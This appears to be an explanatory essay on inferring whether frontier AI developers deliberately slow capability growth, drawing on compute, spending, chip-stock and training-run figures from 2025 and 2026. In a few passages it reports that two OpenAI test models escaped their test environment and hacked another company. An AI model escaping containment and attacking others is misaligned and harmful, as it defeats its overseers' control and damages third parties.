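# Inferring developers' deliberate restraint from compute and investment trends

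## Why the cause of an AI slowdown matters

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. For more than a decade, they have put more computation and money into each generation of models. Outside observers track this growth through estimates of the computation used for each model, company accounts, and figures on chips and data centers. When the growth slows, they have to work out why. Chips or electricity may have run short, returns may have been disappointing, a government may have intervened, or the developers may have decided to hold back. Deliberate restraint refers only to the last case, in which a developer chooses to advance capabilities more slowly than its chips, money and knowledge would allow.

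Trend figures alone rarely show whether a slowdown was deliberate. Suppose one developer can buy only 100,000 chips, while another owns 200,000 and decides to train its next model on half of them. If both train for the same length of time, an outsider will estimate the same amount of training compute for each. Statisticians and philosophers of science call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same data, so nobody can choose between them from the data alone.

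The problem mattered little in practice while every developer seemed to be going as fast as it could. In 2026, several of their chief executives said that the industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This became known as pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. If developers do begin to pace themselves, people outside the companies will want to verify it.

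### Basic terms

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. These steps consist of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total doesn't depend on how fast the training runs. For example, 100,000 chips each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second will perform about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 50,000 of the same chips will perform the same number in 200 days.

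Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. A developer can keep improving a pretrained model for months by doing more of this later training, so a gap between pretraining runs doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stopped.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Companies decided on much of this spending well before the chips were in use.

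Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If better methods halve the compute required for a given capability each year, a developer that keeps its training compute constant gains as much each year as it would by doubling its compute and keeping its old methods. A developer that wanted to slow its capability gains would therefore also have to limit its research on methods, and constant training compute would not prove that it had done so.

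### Four causes of a slowdown

A technical limit applies when a developer cannot get more compute in the time available, or cannot turn it into better models. The chip factories may be full, the power connection may be two years away, or the known methods may be exhausted. An economic limit applies when the chips are for sale, but the next model would not earn back its cost or nobody will finance it. Deliberate restraint requires that the developer could have gone faster and chose not to.

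An imposed slowdown is one that a government forces on a developer. The United States came close to a pure case in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It had to rely on export control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. Anyone who looked only at which models were available that month could have mistaken the ban for deliberate restraint by Anthropic.

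One way to picture the four causes is as ceilings on training compute. Let T be the ceiling that chips, power and known methods set, E the one that expected returns and finance set, G the one that governments set, and R the one that the developer sets for itself. Outsiders observe, at best, the compute that results:

C = min(T, E, G, R)

The lowest limit on growth is the binding constraint, and relaxing any other would change nothing. Suppose the available chips would let a developer quadruple its training compute in a year, investors will fund a tripling, no government interferes, and the developer has pledged not to exceed a fivefold increase. Compute then triples because funding is the lowest limit. The pledge may be sincere, but it has had no effect, and an observer who credits it with the slower growth is mistaken. If the developer lowers the pledge to a doubling, the pledge becomes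 the binding constraint, and more chips or money would make no difference.

In practice, the causes of a slowdown are hard to separate because they affect one another. A shortage of chips raises their price, so a technical limit appears in a company's accounts as an economic one. The prospect of regulation may deter lenders before any rule exists. A developer that expects a government to intervene may slow down early and describe the decision as voluntary.

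### The pacing debate of 2026

*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) recalled that Anthropic had already said in June 2026 that the world would do well to have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, arguing that competition presses each company and country not to slow alone, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,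 saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it misbehaved as OpenAI's had. He proposed three steps: ongoing employee-like access for outside evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between those countries' governments and authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed by itself only to the first, as the other two depended on others. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also sided with Amodei.

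The US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, both refused. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and, according to The Straits Times, called the warnings a hoax. China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China; both replies appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Six companies signed an accord with Trump at the end of September, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems' role in building their successors,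 but he still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint is the gap between a developer's actual compute or spending and the counterfactual path, which is what the developer would have done if it had pursued its ordinary commercial interest with the same chips, money and knowledge, under the same laws. If the actual path is lower, the developer held back by the difference. Observers can't see the counterfactual path and have to estimate it, so any error in the estimate becomes an error about the developer's intentions.

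Neither growth nor stagnation in compute is evidence of whether a developer is holding back. A developer that doubles its training compute in a year has held back if it would otherwise have quadrupled it, while one whose compute stayed flat because its chips never arrived has not. Amodei said that under pacing "progress will still seem fast" and that developers would keep training models, so anyone who credits restraint only after a visible stop will miss the only kind he proposes.

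Inability is the easiest thing to mistake for restraint, partly because a developer that is short of chips looks better if it describes the shortage as a decision. The reverse also happens, when a company that has chosen to wait blames its suppliers to avoid alarming shareholders. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's record as mixed in this way. It says the company sometimes does the right thing at a sacrifice and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its actions in ways that are not obvious. To distinguish these cases, an observer has to ask what the developer would have done if it had obtained the missing chips.

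Ordinary commercial caution is harder to separate from deliberate restraint because it also involves a choice. A developer that skips a training run because the resulting model would lose money is choosing to go slower than it could afford to, but most people wouldn't call that restraint. The counterfactual should therefore be a company that acts in its own interest, rather than one that spends all its money. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, used this point against Amodei in posts quoted by The Straits Times. He wrote that developers could slow down without anyone's permission and should stop presenting their motive as purely altruistic, since they face massive liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

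Sacks may well be right about the motive, but product liability explains some delays better than others. It gives a company a strong reason to keep a risky model from customers and a weaker reason to delay training a model it could keep to itself. The weaker reason still exists because a model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company during testing. Whatever part of a delay fear of lawsuits would have caused anyway belongs with the economic limits, and only the rest is restraint.

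A developer can also delay a release while continuing development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added to his endorsement that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers and anyone who charts the test scores of released models would notice a slowdown. Inside the company, however, models would keep improving, and the unreleased model could help build the next one. Withholding a release may protect the public from misuse, but it does nothing about the acceleration that worries Amodei.

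Release dates can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a real slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* counted it against Anthropic that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay. This is weak evidence, because developers train and test a model before they release it, so a launch on 22 September mostly reflects work done before the 12th. A developer that slowed down that week might have kept launching products for some time.

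### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to know the cause of a slowdown because some causes last longer than others. Suppose the growth of training compute drops from fourfold to twofold a year. Over three years, compute would then grow by a factor of 8 instead of 64, so a forecast depends heavily on which rate it assumes. If growth dropped because chip factories are full, the lower rate is a sensible guess until new factories open. If developers are holding back, the spare capacity is still there, and a change of mind at one company could restore much of the lost growth within months. A forecaster who mistakes restraint for a technical limit will fail to predict that jump, while one who mistakes a technical limit for restraint will keep predicting a rebound that does not come.

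Rival developers need to know the cause of a slowdown to decide whether to reciprocate. If OpenAI mistook a chip shortage at Anthropic for restraint and slowed down in return, it would weaken its competitive position without gaining any restraint from Anthropic, and it would lose more once the chips arrived. The opposite mistake may be worse for everyone. If a rival mistakes real restraint for weakness and presses its advantage, the developer that held back learns that restraint puts it at a disadvantage. Promises that depend on what others do are especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake. The Tech Trenches critic called an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, one "that never has to be kept". Such a pledge can work when the parties can check on one another, but when they can't, the criticism is close to the truth.

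Deliberate restraint is even harder to infer across countries. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, wondered what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute. While such restrictions limit Chinese developers, an American observer who sees one slow down can attribute it to a lack of compute rather than a choice, and would have little reason to respond with restraint at home.

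Governments have to judge whether voluntary promises are enough. A government that mistakes a shortage for a kept promise may decide that it needs no law, and learn that it does only when the shortage ends. If it overlooks real restraint, it may burden a careful developer with rules meant for careless ones. Governments have little evidence to go on so far. The Tech Trenches critic argued that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the company had really put off its next training run. Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi reported that developers, who have intellectual property to protect, were not giving them the full employee-like access originally promised. Under the White House accord, the signatories are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according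 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor's task is to monitor the safety of models, and none of the milestones that the White House announced covers whether a developer is advancing more slowly than it could.

The problem is most acute for investors, because the same chart can support opposite valuations. If a developer trains less because customers will not pay for better models, its data centers are worth less than they cost. If it trains less by choice, demand may be intact, and the company is temporarily giving up some revenue or some of its lead. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its capability gains relative to competitors, as Tech Trenches noted. Share prices do little to distinguish the two causes. During the September debate the Nasdaq fell by more than 1%, and a headline in NDTV Profit's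 *'Traitors, Beware'* attributed the fall to the calls for a slowdown and to oil at $110, without separating their effects.

Company spending is also an unreliable way to judge the executives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the industry kept investing heavily while its leaders endorsed pacing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Some of this may be hypocrisy, but companies can use a data center to serve customers, run safety experiments or train the next frontier model, and investment figures don't show which.

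## What compute and spending figures measure

Most claims about an AI slowdown rest on one of four measures: the capital expenditure of cloud companies, the world's stock of AI chips, the compute each developer uses, or the training compute of individual models. Companies count their capital expenditure precisely, but much of it is unrelated to frontier developers. Training compute is much closer to what pacing would limit, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it from indirect evidence. The measures also grow at very different rates. In 2025, cloud companies' capital expenditure grew about 1.7-fold and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold, so switching measures partway through a chart can create the false appearance of a slowdown.

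### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle report their capital expenditure every quarter and usually tell investors what to expect next. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that these five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their accounts cover most of the construction. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), the big cloud companies' spending was growing at a fairly steady 70% a year, and the companies expected similar growth for 2026. Total AI capital expenditure was then approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of gross world product.

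Companies publish their spending figures within weeks of the end of each quarter, and the totals contain little error. It is harder to tell how much compute the money bought, because the totals combine chips with land, buildings and power equipment, and Amazon's include warehouses. AI chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more spending buys about 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much compute. If spending stopped growing, the compute bought each year would still grow by about 30%. When chip prices rise, companies can spend more without getting more compute.

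Capital expenditure also shows who paid for the chips, which may not be the company that uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. A data center that Amazon builds for Anthropic appears first as capital expenditure in Amazon's accounts and later as a running cost in Anthropic's. Adding the two together counts the same chips twice, but looking only at Anthropic's capital expenditure misses most of its growth in compute.

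### Chip sales and installed capacity

Counting chips avoids some of the problems with prices. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from the shipments and revenue of Nvidia and other chip designers. It then converts those sales into H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled within a year.

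Not all of those chips were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, compared with about 12 million if they take two quarters. A change in installation times could therefore raise or lower the growth in working compute by several million H100 equivalents with no change in sales.

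Satellite images and building permits provide a partial check, because a large data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI uses both to track individual sites. The largest it knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Images can show that a building exists and has cooling equipment, but not what its chips are working on.

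The stock of chips also reacts slowly to a change in sales. If the total tripled to 20 million in 2025, manufacturers sold about 13 million H100 equivalents that year. If they sold 13 million again in each of the next two years and nobody retired any old chips, the stock would grow by about 65% in the first year and 39% in the second. Someone watching only the stock might not notice in the first year that sales had stopped growing.

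### What each developer uses

For a single developer, the best figures come from the company itself. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents by assuming a mix of chips for each year and looking up how much power each type needs. Capacity tripled each year while compute grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer.

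Anthropic's compute is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both can be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, because the bill covers the whole year and the capacity figure is for the end of it. The memo's figure is also a competitor's estimate, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had at least one million H100 equivalents.

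Estimates for Google DeepMind and for Meta's frontier division are even less reliable. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shared the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Meta also divides its chips between frontier models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Either company could move a large amount of compute into or out of frontier work without buying or selling any chips.

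Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, it is unclear which compute to count as theirs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, or at most 50%. Compute can also move between developers. In May 2026, xAI's owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic without changing the world's capital expenditure or chip stock.

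The delay depends on what a company chooses to publish. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates covered December 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing very fast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the previous year. Reporters had put Anthropic's compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says the company's prospectus later gave $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for those six months, so in this case the leaked total of about $9 billion was nearly right.

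### Training compute per model

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate the training compute of a model. If they know its size and how much data it learned from, they can use a standard approximation for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which it trained. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the active ones. If outsiders know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, as in the 100-day example earlier. Frontier developers now publish few of these figures, so estimators have to infer them from prices, response speeds, reported chip purchases and comparisons with older models. An error in any of these figures leads directly to an error in C.

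Epoch AI keeps the main public database, which covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The database is weakest for the most recent models, where a new slowdown would appear. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Models enter the database only after their developers make them public, which may be months after training ended, so models kept inside the company never appear. Many known models also lack a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable new base models for 2023, and only 44 had an estimate. Late reporting can also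 look like a decline. The same report found that the number of notable models per year had fallen slightly since 2021, and in one scenario Epoch AI assumed that late reporting explained the whole drop.

The 2025 report counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a single model because R1 was V3 with further training. That is reasonable for counting large training runs, but the count leaves out whatever a developer gains by improving an existing model.

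### From total investment to frontier training

Only part of the world's AI investment goes to the companies that could practice pacing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30%, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. The five companies' combined share was therefore probably less than half. Epoch AI didn't attempt a full breakdown of the remainder, but it suggested that this includes compute used by smaller developers, by companies that run freely downloadable models, and for AI in images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

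These developers' decisions therefore have only a weak effect on the total. Suppose they account for 40% of new AI investment, which would otherwise have grown by 70%, and they cut their spending by a quarter. The total is then 10% lower than it would have been, and its growth falls from 70% to 53%. The drop would be smaller if other buyers took the chips they gave up, and when chips are scarce the total might not change at all. A decline in the total could just as easily start with spending outside frontier development, for instance if Meta decided that it had enough chips for advertising.

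The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's compute spending. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI broke down the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. About $2 billion went to serving customers and about $5 billion to research and development. Most of the research compute was used for experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority for the final training runs of products such as GPT-4.5. Researchers also find better methods through experiments, and a developer that froze the size of its largest run could use the compute it saved to run more of them.

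By a rough calculation, a final training run can use less than 1% of a developer's annual compute. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, one million H100 equivalents would perform 10^26 FLOP in 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days. A real run would use fewer chips for longer, but its share of the year's compute would be the same. Anthropic had at least one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have doubled or canceled a run of this size without visibly changing its total compute.

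What matters most for pacing is compute allocation, the division of a developer's compute among training, experiments, serving customers and safety work. If T is the total and s the share that goes to capability research, meaning experiments and training that aim at more capable models, then capability research receives

K = s × T

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 64% of them to capability research. A year later it has 200 units and gives capability research 20%. Compute for capability research has fallen from 64 units to 40, a drop of 37.5%, while the developer's power capacity, chip count and probably its spending have doubled. Total compute would have had to grow 3.2-fold to keep capability research level. If the total had quadrupled, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and again in 2025, capability research would have received 80 units. That is 25% more than before, but 69%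 less than the 256 units it would have received at an unchanged share, so compute for capability research can grow even when a developer makes a large cut to its share.

A developer whose total compute stays at 100 units can more than triple its capability research by raising the share of compute it devotes to that research from 20% to 64%. Anyone who tracks chips and spending would conclude that the developer had stopped growing. Only the developer knows the share, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing it.

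### Why spending reacts late

A developer can change how it allocates compute in days, but its spending depends on contracts it signed long before. A large data center takes years to plan, connect to the grid and fill with chips, and the owner usually wants a customer to commit before it builds. Spending in 2026 therefore reflects what executives expected in 2024 and 2025, well before most of them talked about pacing.

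Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how large such commitments can become. On 2 November 2026, the company reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. The National Law Review noted that this total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts. Eight days later, a new version of the filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

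Anthropic will owe much of this money whether or not it uses the compute, including at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). In an earlier confidential prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes UK. The $518 billion and $900.9 billion totals use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much Anthropic's plans grew in the autumn.

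An observer can learn more from the payment schedule than from the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. In the first half of 2026 it was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $18 billion, roughly a quarter as much. The comparison is loose, because spending had already risen by the autumn and accounting rules can spread a payment over several years. Still, if Anthropic had given up capability research on the day of the filing, its compute bill would very probably have kept rising. The rise also continues after 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves an average of about $117 billion a year, excluding any new contracts.

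Spending could also fall without Anthropic deciding to cut it. Sean explained that under the three cloud contracts, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. If a grid connection comes six months late, the payments will be late too, and the quarterly accounts will show a dip in spending.

Some of Anthropic's compute is much easier to give up. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the terms of the Colossus deal from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to $4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also relied on about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. That expense moved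 the company from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Contracts like these could reveal a change of plan within a quarter or two, which makes them more useful to an observer than the $900.9 billion, much of which Anthropic will pay in the 2030s and 2040s.

### The 10^26 disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute against a developer's own figures. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 FLOP. He added that many had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's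 Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied there with a revision of his own. He had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working out what size of model would give the company plausible profit margins. His assumptions were 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them, and the standard approximation gives

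6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Together, these two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter of its original value, though neither looks drastic alone. The definition of an operation is also somewhat ambiguous. Chips commonly perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so the total can double even when the chips and running time are the same.

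How much this damages the trend depends on whether the error changed over time. If outsiders' estimates were too high by a factor b₁ in one year and b₂ in the next, then

estimated growth = true growth × (b₂ / b₁)

Suppose the estimates are 10^26 FLOP for a developer's 2025 model and 4 × 10^26 FLOP for its 2026 successor. If both are four times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct. If only the second is four times too high, the developer's training compute did not grow at all, and anyone relying on the estimates would miss the halt. Kaplan's statement covers models released in 2026, so we can't use it to tell which case is closer to the truth.

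Correcting the data can also create a false slowdown. An analyst who lowers the 2026 estimates but not those for earlier years will get a chart that shows Anthropic's growth slowing abruptly in 2026, the year its chief executive called for pacing. That slowdown might be real, or it might result entirely from Anthropic publishing a correction for that year and not for the others.

Comparing a developer's compute with the industry trend is just as risky. xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run in the industry would have reached 10^27 by the summer of 2026, more than ten times what most of that year's Claude models used. Yet some of those models advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress,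 which also made training compute an insufficient guide to capability.

The disclosure may affect forecasts beyond Anthropic. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. If other developers also needed less compute than outsiders assumed, the true number will be lower than projected, and the shortfall would be poor evidence that any developer had held back.

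Kaplan's word "most" also allows for much larger models. Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If a company released ten models in a year, nine at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 10^27, it could truthfully say that most used less than 10^26. The frontier trend follows the largest runs, so the 10^27 model would affect it more than the other nine.

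## The slowdown to expect without restraint

Training compute for frontier models will probably soon fall below its past trend even if every developer is going as fast as it can, because part of the past growth came from sources that can't last. The easiest way to estimate growth without restraint is to extend the past trend, for example by assuming that fivefold annual growth will continue, but that estimate will then be too high.

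### What growth in training compute consists of

The compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

C = N × P × t × u

N is the number of chips, P is the peak number of operations each chip performs in a second, t is the length of the run in seconds, and u is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Because the factors multiply, their annual growth rates do too. Epoch AI estimated these rates for the largest models since 2018:

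| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Utilization | about 1.1× | 1.0–1.2× |

The four rates multiply to about 4.0, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by fitting a trend to training compute directly. The two figures differ slightly because developers disclose different details for different models, so each rate is based on its own set of models. The fivefold figure is higher because it covers only the five largest language models at any time, and only since 2020.

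Utilization contributes the least and cannot exceed 100%. It may fall as runs get larger, because more chips have to exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit of present technology at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run. Beyond that, chips would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. The limit is 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, or a little over two years of growth at the old rate. If developers reach it, their chip numbers will rise faster than their training compute. The same would happen if they chose to give training a smaller share of their chips.

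### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that starts a run is largely committed to the methods and chips it has that day. Suppose it wants a finished model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it can perform more operations, but with older technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful compute from a run of t years is proportional to

t × e^(−g × t)

which is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithmic progress is worth a factor of 3 a year and better hardware for the same money a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With a longer run, the developer would have done better to wait and start later.

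In Epoch AI's more recent data, training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months for the best length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date, so some developers may already have reached the limit.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times, if nothing else changes. After two years, the largest run would be about 13 times its original size instead of 25, even without deliberate restraint by any developer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reaches a similar result with a different method. It estimates how much compute past models would have used if each had trained for exactly one year on its own hardware, and finds growth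 of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by linking several data centers for one training run, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They would then need a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can't grow indefinitely.

The best length for a training run also depends on how fast methods improve. If algorithmic progress were worth a factor of 6 a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same formula would give 5.7 months. A developer whose research had sped up might therefore cut its runs from nine months to six. During the year of that change, growth in training compute would fall from 3.6 times to 2.4 times, which would look like a sharp slowdown even though the company's capabilities were accelerating. An observer needs the dates of the runs as well as their size to recognize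 this case, in which run lengths level off or fall while the number of chips per run keeps growing.

### Longer lead times

Length of run limits a single model. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that a developer's whole stock of compute would also grow more slowly, for a reason that has nothing to do with caution about AI. The argument starts from the time it takes to obtain more compute at each scale:

| Next step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
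|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors will probably pay for a tenfold expansion, see what customers will pay for the product, and then decide on the next expansion. They could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but they don't know what the resulting models will earn, and a mistake would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Each round takes at least as long as the construction, which takes longer each time. A tenfold expansion in two years is growth of 3.2 times a year. If the next takes three years, growth falls to 2.2 times a year,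 and if the one after that takes four, it falls to 1.8.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of total compute. Longer lead times should therefore slow the growth of the compute stock first and of the largest training runs later, and the delay between the announcement of a site and its opening should grow.

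The size of the effect is doubtful. Elsewhere, the same essay appears to use a central estimate of eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and it calls four months plausible. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, or about four months. More importantly, the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared at the two largest independent developers by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth in compute spending in November 2026 at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, both well above the 2.2x of 2025.

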